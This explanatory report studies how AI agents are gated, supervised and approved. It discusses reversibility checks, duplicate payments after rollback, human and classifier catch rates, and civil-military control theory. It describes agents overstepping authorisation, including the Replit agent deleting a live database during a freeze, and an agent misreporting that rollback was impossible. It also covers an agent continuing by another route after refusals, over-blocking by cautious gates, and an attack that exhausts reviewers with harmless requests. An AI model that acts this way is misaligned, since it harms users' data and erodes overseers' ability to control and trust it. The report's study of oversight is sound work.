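A system can try to work out how it would reverse a proposed action instead of looking up the action's class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A person first records which tools exactly reverse others, which compensate for others at some loss, and which permanently use up a resource or send something outside. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these relations for a series of steps that would reverse the action, checking any conditions against the current records.

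Each step back has a score between 0 and 1. For an exact reversal, the score is the author's confidence in the relation. For a compensating step, POLAR multiplies that confidence by one minus the loss, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10% give 0.81. Rebooking a cancelled flight, for example, is compensation rather than exact reversal because the passenger gets a new reservation number. A route's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any action whose best route scores below 0.80.

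Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. The clearest gains were in the airline tests, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, although customers may legitimately ask for them. The retail score of one larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

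Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. For one model, the researchers tried a version that recognised only exact reversals. The airline tools had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from changing bookings. The scores also measured whether the agent completed its task, not whether POLAR prevented harm. POLAR never carried out any of the routes it found.

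Unlike a class label, POLAR gives a reviewer a list of steps to check. If one step is to rebook the same flight, an airline employee can point out that the flight is full. But like the registry, the list depends on what someone wrote down beforehand. If that person forgot to record that a tool also notifies an outside company, POLAR could find steps that seem to undo the action and approve it, even though it is irreversible.

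### Rewinding the agent

Many agent products let a user return the agent to a *checkpoint*, a saved earlier state of its work, and try again. Rewinding does not undo payments or messages the agent has already sent, and the agent may then repeat them because it no longer has a record of them.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob. The program crashes after the payment goes through, the system restores the agent to an earlier point, and the agent sends the payment again. Banks guard against this with reference numbers. An ordinary program repeats its request with the same number, so the bank ignores the duplicate. A language model writes the request again and may generate a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a second payment and Bob receives $1,000.

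In tests with a simulated bank, all ten runs in which the agent was restored to an earlier state produced a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none. The tests used one model in a situation built to cause the problem, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or related faults in 12 agent frameworks. Restoring an agent may also bring back a one-time approval that it has already used, and only a record kept outside the agent can show that the approval has been used.

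Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a similar outside record of every irreversible action. After a restore, a model would compare each new request with that record. If the agent was repeating an earlier payment, the system would return the old receipt and send no money. If the agent was trying something different, the system would stop and require an explicit decision to change course. They did not build or test this design. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later set out formal rules for restarting an agent and checked five frameworks against them.

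### The Replit deletion

An agent can be wrong about whether it can undo what it did, so asking it may not help when ratings and searches are unreliable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin asked the agent whether it could undo the deletion, and its answer was wrong.

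The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated", and that the company now makes sure the agent searches Replit's documentation before answering. The Stack pointed out that the quick-start guide at the time already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he had since learned.

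The agent's mistake could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from nothing. Before an action, the opposite mistake is worse, because an agent that wrongly expects a backup to exist may delete something without asking. Evidence of whether a backup exists has to come from the system that holds it.

That evidence also goes out of date. After the incident, Replit began separating the development database, where developers experiment, from the live one that customers use, so rolling back to a checkpoint no longer affects the live database. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, in May 2026 a rollback left the development database unchanged unless the user chose to include it. By November, a rollback restored that database automatically.

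The live database now has its own recovery history. Replit keeps seven days of it by default, but a customer can shorten this to six hours or switch it off. Users with read-only access cannot restore anything. Restoring replaces the current data with the old data, so it would erase every order placed since the deletion. An editor who noticed the loss after an hour could recover almost everything, but after eight days might find nothing to restore unless the company also kept daily backups for longer than a week.

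### What to establish before calling an action reversible

Before the software company lets its agent delete the branch old-checkout without asking, someone has to find a complete copy of the branch's latest commit, because an older copy would lack the most recent work. The agent, or someone who will be available, must have permission to restore that copy. The company also needs to know whether the deletion would trigger anything else, such as an automatic job that removes the branch's test server, since restoring the code would not bring the server back.

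A backup has to last longer than a mistaken deletion is likely to go unnoticed. Engineers set this branch aside months ago and may not notice that it is missing for several more months, so a seven-day backup would probably expire before they tried to restore it. Someone should also test the restore on an unimportant branch before relying on it for an important one, and should include a case where a colleague has since created a new branch with the same name.

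The company could meet most of these requirements with a fixed script that copies the branch to an archive, checks that the latest commits match, and keeps the copy for a year. The deletion could then move from "approval needed" to "allowed with notice". The agent could still archive and delete so many branches that nobody could sort out which ones mattered, so a limit on the total would be sensible. A reversible action can also provoke a reaction from outsiders that restoring the original state would not undo.

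## Do human approvers catch the dangerous action, and when is it worth asking?

If the company can't find a safe way to restore the old-checkout branch, it can require someone's approval before the agent deletes it. The approval protects the branch only if that person would refuse a wrong deletion. An approver's *catch rate* is the share of dangerous proposed actions that the approver blocks. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test that measured catch rates for people and for the classifier behind auto mode.

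### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

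The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. *Approval fatigue*, the decline of attention in people who must approve too often, would produce this pattern. But Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the fall reflects which testers were answering rather than how tired they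 were.

With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The study's set-up raises more serious doubts. Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product that did better, and reported the results in the article announcing that product's new default. The testers were also not protecting their own work. Someone who thinks nothing in a test environment matters may understand a destructive command and approve it anyway, and the test can't distinguish that from failing to read it. An engineer whose own unfinished branch was about to be deleted would have more reason to look. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch, because its main job is to judge whether the user authorised an action, and these commands presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for.

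### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real work, where people did have something to lose. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity of harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

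This comparison has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Those who follow that advice will do more of their work on live systems in manual mode, and a mistake on a live system is more likely to score 7 whoever approves it. The figures also leave out every session that the safety systems didn't flag. A model graded the harm, so a consistent error in how it judged the users' wishes could have widened or narrowed the gap. The result agrees with the results from the planted commands, but it can't show that switching a particular user to auto mode would reduce the harm.

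Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, responded to the announcement on his blog (2026). He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which came from a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. In that test, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test included no human approvers, so it can't show whether auto mode resists such attacks better than a person would.

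### Eighteen requests in plain language

An independent experiment found much more careful approvers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. They were most lenient about a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. They blocked the other six about two thirds of the time.

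Several differences could explain why this catch rate is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had no other work to do, read a plain description of each action instead of a command, and answered only 18 requests. More than a third of those requests were overreach, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to expect it. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones while trying to write code. Their situation is closer to a programmer's ordinary day, but their 13.6% catch rate isn't a general limit on what human approvers can do. Neither group had anything at stake, so the artificial setting can't fully explain the low rate in Anthropic's study.

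For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the actions first. It allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Participants approved 46% of those seven. Asking them therefore gave less protection than having the model block all ten, though blocking would also have stopped three actions that the task required.

The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the requests came, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Altogether they blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions, or about 40%. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, though it may have felt cautious. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly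 in control, so users' sense of control doesn't show whether the requests protect them.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Auto mode's 89% also depends on the test. When Anthropic first described the system in March 2026, it reported results on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help its user went beyond what the user had authorised. An Anthropic employee had either refused the action or flagged it later. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 (17%), and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

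On its own, the classifier's more cautious first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks to test auto mode on harder requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones. Over a third of the changes were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Even among the 160 changes that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute these results to a very different workload and don't see them as contradicting the 17% miss rate. The test dates from April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about repositories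 and unsaved work. After that change and others, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

| Test | Actions to catch | Approver | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands, one per session | Paid testers | 13.6% |
| Anthropic, August | The same commands | Auto mode | 89% |
| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions | Auto mode | 83% |
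| Ji and colleagues | Unauthorised changes in ambiguous tasks | Auto mode | 19% |
| Yan | Actions beyond the user's request | Lay users who approved everything | 59.6% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because only the two August tests used the same actions. The branch deletion in the earlier example is more like the ambiguous tasks than a clearly dangerous command, since "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches to delete and the agent's command may look ordinary. Nobody has measured how well human approvers would do on Ji and colleagues' tasks, but they might have an advantage if they knew what they had meant by the request.

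Anthropic's own advice reflects this uncertainty. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, when it already had the 13.6% figure, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense if someone checking one important change catches far more than someone answering their fiftieth prompt. But Anthropic's study didn't include such careful reviewers, so their catch rate remains unknown.

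### Why people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The figure is more worrying because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They often reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. But it does show that users object readily when they can understand what they are approving and care about the answer. Approving plans could therefore replace some approvals of single actions.

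Many users also turn prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. A company that requires a prompt for every action may get no approvals from these users.

Fatigue is only one reason human review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and judged that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains, so even a rested and careful reviewer could approve something dangerous. People who lose files are more likely to file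 a report than people who don't, so these numbers help explain how damage happens but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. It suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action. For old-checkout, the prompt would say something like "This deletes the only copy of 41 commits" instead of showing only the Git command. Refusing a request doesn't prevent the damage if the agent then does the same damage another way. One interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued by another route and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

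### What users do instead of approving

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

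Supervising by interruption works for a draft or code, because someone who notices a mistake after two minutes can still correct it. It helps little with the customer email, which has already reached four thousand people by the time anyone interrupts. People also seem to interrupt mostly for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%.

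A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the 998,481 tool calls in the study's sample of customers' agents. That is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, and "involved" covers much more than approving the action. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which have more steps to follow.

The 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible come to about 8,000 in this sample, but that share is a poor guide to how much of the harm a gate on irreversible actions could prevent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them irreversible, and each call has a 1% chance of being wrong. If a wrong irreversible call costs $10,000 on average and any other wrong call costs $5, the expected loss is $800 from the eight irreversible calls and about $50 from the other 992, so the eight cause 94% of the expected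 harm. If a wrong irreversible call instead only erases worthless logs, at a cost of $1, the eight cause less than 1% of the expected harm, even though they are the same share of calls.

### A rule for asking

A company can decide whether asking for approval is worthwhile by comparing its expected loss with and without it. If *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead and nobody repairs the damage, *r* is the share of that loss that someone can recover, and *R* is the cost of recovering it, then the total loss from a wrong action is (1−*r*)*L* + *R*. The expected loss without approval is *p*[(1−*r*)*L* + *R*]. An approver who catches a share *d* of wrong actions prevents that share of the expected loss.

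Asking also has costs. Every request takes up attention and time, worth *c*. The approver may refuse a good action as well. If *f* is the chance of that and *V* is the value of the action, the company loses (1−*p*)·*f*·*V* on average, since the action is good with probability 1−*p*. It should ask when the loss prevented is greater than these costs:

*p*·*d*·[(1−*r*)*L* + *R*] > *c* + (1−*p*)·*f*·*V*

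Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, reasoned in a similar way in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He described a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It compared the expected benefits and costs of acting, asking and doing nothing, then acted if the chance was high, did nothing if it was low, and asked if it was in between. Those users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so their answer settled the question. Someone asked to approve an agent's shell command may not know whether it is safe, so a rule for approving agents' actions has to include the catch rate.

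Two examples show how much the result varies. In the first, an agent edits a file under version control. A mistake would cost $50 if left in place, but someone can restore the old version with $2 worth of time. In the second, the agent permanently deletes data worth $100,000. In both, the chance of error is 1% and the approver never refuses a good action.

| | File edit | Unrecoverable deletion |
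|---|---|---|
| Loss without recovery, *L* | $50 | $100,000 |
| Share recoverable, *r* | All of it | None |
| Cost of recovery, *R* | $2 | $0 |
| Cost of a wrong action, (1−*r*)*L* + *R* | $2 | $100,000 |
| Saved by asking at *d* = 0.17 | A third of a cent | $170 |
| Saved by asking at *d* = 0.05 | A tenth of a cent | $50 |

The participants in Yan's experiment who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each request, which costs 20 cents for an engineer paid $90 an hour. At the higher catch rate, asking about the edit would cost about sixty times what it saves, and even a perfect approver would save only two cents. Asking about the deletion is worthwhile even if the approver catches only one mistake in twenty, as long as more than about one deletion in 25,000 is wrong.

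A low catch rate is therefore a poor reason to stop asking for approval when the possible loss is very large, though it does make the approval unreliable. At *d* = 0.17, asking reduces the expected loss only from $1,000 to $830. Unless the deletion is worth more than $830, the company would do better to forbid it. It could also save a copy first. If the copy reduced the cost of a mistake to $50 in repair work, the expected loss would fall to 50 cents. The company has no similar safeguard for the customer email, so the quality of the approval matters more there.

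The term for refused good actions matters most when a cautious classifier answers the requests. Anthropic's first stage alone would catch about ten percentage points more overeager actions than both stages together, but would wrongly block about eight points more of the ordinary ones. If one action in a hundred is wrong (*p* = 0.01), using the first stage alone is better only if the loss from a wrong action is at least roughly 80 times the loss from refusing a good one. If only one in ten thousand is wrong, the loss must be nearly 8,000 times as large. Refusing a good action often does little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to do the job, but it happens far more often.

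### What a request costs

Eight seconds of reading is close to the minimum for *c*. The approver may need several minutes to return to other work after the interruption, and the agent may wait an hour for an answer. In some jobs, the approver must also be an expert who examines the whole case.

*Where AI agents pay off*, by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, and says that the fees for running the model "frequently" make up another 20 to 25%. The oversight figure is widely quoted, including in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB. McKinsey gives no sample or method for the figure. It covers only costs that vary with the amount of work, so it leaves out fixed costs such as the staff who maintain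 the agent. McKinsey notes that model fees are significant for tasks such as writing code, so the split could be quite different for a programming agent.

To work out the cost of one request from that percentage, a company would also have to know how many jobs a person reviews. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If oversight costs three times as much as the model and experts review 15% of runs, each review costs $20 for every dollar of model fees per run. This calculation combines figures for two somewhat different banking jobs, so it is only illustrative, but it shows how an expert's review could cost a hundred times as much as a programmer's click. With *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.17, a $20 review would be worthwhile only for losses above about $12,000. If the expert caught 80% of mistakes, that threshold would fall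 to $2,500. Spending more on each review can therefore be worthwhile if the extra time makes the reviewer much more likely to notice a mistake.

### How needless requests weaken important ones

The rule treats each request separately, but Anthropic's testers suggest that requests affect one another. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% over 50 needless prompts, asking about the $100,000 deletion at the end saves $50 instead of $170. The 50 prompts cost $10 in attention and $120 in lost protection. The lost protection averages $2.40 per prompt, twelve times the cost of reading it, so a company that counts only the eight seconds spent reading each prompt will ask too often.

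*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate, using 125 actions by programming agents. The reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this weakness by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. After 50 harmless actions, a system that referred most of them to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time, while a system that referred about a quarter still stopped it.

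These results follow from Turan's assumptions about how people tire, and no real reviewers took part. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even at the beginning, so real reviewers may have much less room to get worse. Yan's experiment doesn't show the effect. Participants who received 10 requests approved slightly more of the overreach (46%) than those who received 18 (40%). Fatigue could still set in over hundreds of requests, but the result suggests that shortening an already short list won't by itself make people more careful.

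A company can measure the effect among its own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the people overseeing it notice, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If engineers at the software company refuse eight of ten planted deletions in the morning and two of ten in the afternoon, the company can use those catch rates to decide how many requests to send in each half of the day. The planted requests have to be harmless if approved, and rare enough not to add to the engineers' fatigue.

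### Keeping the choice open

A request can be useful even when the approver is no better than the agent at spotting a mistake, because it delays an action that nobody can take back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area whose value is still uncertain. Developing it now rules out preserving it later, while leaving it alone keeps both options open. If people will learn more in the meantime, this flexibility is valuable even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. An irreversible project's expected benefits should therefore exceed its expected costs by enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

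Suppose that deleting some old data would save the company $2,000 but has a 1% chance of destroying something worth $100,000. Deleting it today would gain the company $1,000 on average. But the engineer who created the data returns from holiday next week and will know whether anyone needs it. If waiting until then costs $50, the expected gain rises to $1,930, because the company will save the $2,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and avoid the loss in the other. A manager who knows no more than the agent and approves the deletion today would lose the company that extra $930 on average. The request should go to the engineer, or wait until the engineer can answer it. If nobody will know any more next week, waiting only costs the company $50.

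## What does the theory of civilian control say about close supervision?

The rule for asking for approval treats a wrong action as a mistake, but a subordinate may also disobey because it wants something different. Theories of civilian control start from that possibility. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), Feaver wrote that a country needs armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he set aside the danger of a coup and asked how civilians get the military to follow their wishes in everyday decisions about policy and operations.

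### Monitoring, obedience and punishment

Feaver borrowed his model from economics, where it describes an employer who can't be sure what kind of worker they have hired or see everything the worker does. Civilians have the same difficulty with the military as their agent. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether the model suits African democracies, compares civilians to a car owner who relies on a mechanic to say which repairs the car needs, even though the mechanic earns more from expensive ones.

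The two sides make up to three decisions in turn. Civilians first choose how to monitor. In *non-intrusive monitoring*, they rely on general rules, careful selection of senior officers, and outsiders such as journalists who will raise the alarm if something goes wrong. In *intrusive monitoring*, they examine the details of how officers do a task, or decide those details for them, for example when ministers draw up the operational plan themselves. Audits and compulsory reports fall in between. The more time close monitoring takes and the more it worsens decisions, the less civilians are likely to use it.

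The military agent then decides whether to *work* or *shirk*. Working means doing what the civilians would want if they knew everything the agent could do and was doing. Shirking means pursuing the agent's own preferences instead, which need not involve laziness. A general who fights brilliantly for a city that the government told him to leave alone is shirking. So is a staff that exaggerates the number of troops an operation needs so that the government will drop the idea.

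If civilians detect shirking, they decide whether to punish it. They can rebuke an officer in private, force a retirement, cut a budget or start a court-martial. They can also monitor more closely, which is itself a punishment because officers value their autonomy. Economists usually assume that punishment follows automatically once the principal discovers shirking. Feaver dropped that assumption because a president, for example, may be too weak politically to dismiss a popular general.

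Donnithorne, in *Culture Wars*, a study of the US Air Force, simplifies Feaver's formal model to one inequality. The military agent works when

*a*·*g*·*p* > *s* − *w*

Here *a* is the chance that civilians detect shirking, *g* is the chance that they punish shirking they have detected, and *p* is how much the punishment hurts the military agent. (In the rule for asking, *p* is the chance of an error.) The agent values following its own policy at *s* and following the civilians' policy at *w*. It therefore obeys when the punishment it expects is greater than what it would gain by following its own policy instead of the civilians'.

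Suppose a government orders its air force to bomb only a fixed list of fuel depots, but the commanders want to bomb railway yards as well. On an arbitrary scale, the commanders value their own plan at 10 and the government's at 6, so they gain 4 by shirking. They would lose 20 if they were dismissed.

| Situation | Chance of detection, *a* | Chance of punishment, *g* | Expected punishment, *a*·*g*·*p* | Gain from shirking, *s* − *w* | Result |
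|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intrusive monitoring | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Shirks |
| Intrusive monitoring | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | Works |
| Intrusive, but the government is weak | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4 | Shirks |
| Intrusive, but the two sides disagree more | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | Shirks |

The civilians make a similar comparison. If obedience is worth *B* to them and intrusive monitoring costs an extra *m*, moving from the first row to the second is worthwhile when *B* > *m*. If the commanders gained only 1 by shirking, they would obey under either kind of monitoring, so the civilians would gain nothing from the intrusive kind. If the commanders gained 9, even intrusive monitoring would not deter them, though it might still let the government discover and stop the raids on the railway yards.

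Monitoring in this model works mainly by deterrence, whereas an approval gate lets the approver block a bad request before it is carried out. Civilians may detect shirking only after the military has acted. The nearest military equivalent to a gate is for civilians to take back the decision itself, which *Agency Theory* classes as the most intrusive form of monitoring.

### The Cold War and the 1990s

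*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises how Feaver used the model to explain why American officers mostly obeyed during the Cold War and resisted more often afterwards. In Feaver's account, civilians and officers wanted quite different things during the Cold War, and civilians regularly intervened in military matters. Officers nevertheless worked, because intrusive monitoring was fairly easy and they expected punishment if they shirked. President Truman had set that expectation in 1951 by dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, a national hero, even though Truman was unpopular.

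In the 1990s civilians still monitored intrusively, but officers shirked by delaying orders and leaking to the press. Feaver argues that they did so because their preferences had moved even further from those of civilian leaders and punishment had become less likely. A 1986 law had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, and the popular and politically skilled Colin Powell then held the post. President Clinton had a difficult relationship with the armed forces from the start, and Congress and the executive disagreed about security policy. The United States moved from the second row of the table towards the last two.

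This history fits the model, but it is weak evidence of what close monitoring achieved. Civilians monitored officers intrusively in both periods, so the monitoring can't explain why officers behaved differently in each. The comparison does suggest that close monitoring isn't enough to secure obedience, but it covers only two periods in one country, and several things changed between them, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. The political scientist Michael Desch expects civilian control to be easiest when a country faces a serious foreign threat and little trouble at home, which would also predict more friction after the Cold War.

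It's also hard to establish how closely civilians monitored the military. Owens reports Feaver's finding that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but a few paragraphs later he writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight" under Clinton. These descriptions conflict unless they refer to different kinds of oversight. If observers can't agree on whether supervision was close, they will have trouble showing that close supervision worked.

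The model also treats civilians as one principal, although the president and Congress share control of American forces. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) examined three Air Force cases and found that, contrary to what many scholars expect, the service didn't reliably gain freedom when the two disagreed. When the Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft, the president agreed, but Congress, which controlled the money, forbade it.

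### Huntington's case for leaving officers alone

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should decide policy, including whether to go to war, and then leave officers free to run military affairs. He called this *objective control*. In return for autonomy, officers become a professional body that stays out of politics and serves any legitimate government. The alternative, *subjective control*, draws officers into politics by blurring the line between their work and that of civilians. Huntington thought this would divide the officer corps into factions and make it eager for popularity, and therefore worse at both fighting and obeying.

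Under Huntington's argument, officers must still follow orders they think unwise. If a government chooses a war that its generals expect to end in disaster, the generals must give their opinion and then do their best. Their autonomy covers the conduct of operations, where he thought civilian interference would lead to defeat.

Critics have found the argument partly circular, because Huntington builds willingness to obey into his definition of a professional officer and then uses professionalism to explain obedience. *Agency Theory* offers a more generous reading, in which autonomy is an incentive and officers obey on policy so that civilians will leave them alone on operations. This reading brings Huntington's theory close to Feaver's. A harder problem for the theory is that the United States prevailed in the Cold War while its society became more individualistic, whereas Huntington had predicted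 that the country would have to give up much of its liberalism to be secure.

That failure counts against Huntington's wider theory, but it doesn't show that detailed civilian control produces better operations. Feaver accepts that Huntington's form of delegation can be best under some conditions. In the bombing example, it would be best if the commanders and the government wanted nearly the same thing, or if the drawbacks of close monitoring outweighed its benefits.

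### Cohen's case for asking questions

The defence scholar Eliot Cohen rejected Huntington's division of labour in *Supreme Command* (2002). He argued that successful wartime leaders did far more than set a goal and wait for results. Lincoln, for instance, questioned his generals and intervened in operations, which often annoyed them. Cohen describes the relationship between leaders and generals as a tense and exhausting exchange over details as well as broad strategy. In his view, a leader who stays out of this exchange neglects part of the job, because military choices affect whether a war achieves its political purpose.

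Much of what Cohen recommends is questioning, which differs from requiring approval for each action. A prime minister might ask a general why an offensive has to start in May, hear a good answer, and change nothing. The question can still improve the plan by making the general defend its assumptions, and the general remains free to carry it out.

Cohen's evidence comes largely from leaders who won, which limits what it can prove. If many leaders who lost had intervened just as much, intervention wouldn't explain the victories. The usual example of a president who intervened and failed is Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam. Cohen answers that Johnson's real failure was never forcing a debate about strategy. That may be right, but it changes the claim from "leaders who intervene do better" to "leaders who intervene in the right way do better". The second claim is hard to test unless someone can identify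 the right way without knowing who won.

Scholars also disagree about which approach the United States follows. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, has described present-day civil-military relations as "an Eliot Cohen world". Donnelly (2016) replied in *Testing Flournoy Hypothesis* that the defence establishment praises active oversight but behaves as Huntington advised. Owens had written in 2003 that American practice didn't fit Huntington's model in war or peace. Practice may have changed since then, or Owens and Donnelly may define close control differently.

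### When the superior can see more

Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, published by the US National Defense University, proposes a test for when a leader should overrule a particular decision, which neither Huntington's boundary nor Cohen's examples provide. Under this test, leaders should override a subordinate only when their wider view lets them see a danger to the larger enterprise that people further down can't see, and not because they remember doing the job differently themselves.

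Suppose a defence minister knows from secret talks that a neighbouring state will stay out of a war as long as no aircraft cross its border. The minister has good reason to forbid a pursuit across the border that the squadron commander, who doesn't know about the talks, considers safe. But if the minister, a former pilot, also tells the squadron what altitude to fly at, that is the second-guessing Lamb warns against. The minister's rank is the same in both cases, but only the first order uses information that the commander lacks.

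Lamb's test applies to much more than escalation. He argues that an exaggerated fear of micromanagement discouraged senior officers in Iraq and Afghanistan from making brigade commanders adopt tactics that had worked elsewhere. A general who sees twenty brigades can notice a successful method that one brigade has missed, even if the method doesn't affect whether the war spreads.

Lamb also reviewed American operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little oversight did far more damage than too much. Feaver's model makes no such direct claim about results, but Lamb's claim depends on how one classifies each case. He says that other analysts have treated the Iran-Contra scandal and the intervention in Somalia as warnings against micromanagement, whereas he considers them clear cases of insufficient oversight. It is also easy, after a failure, to find a question that someone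 should have asked, which can make oversight look insufficient.

### Where escalation fits

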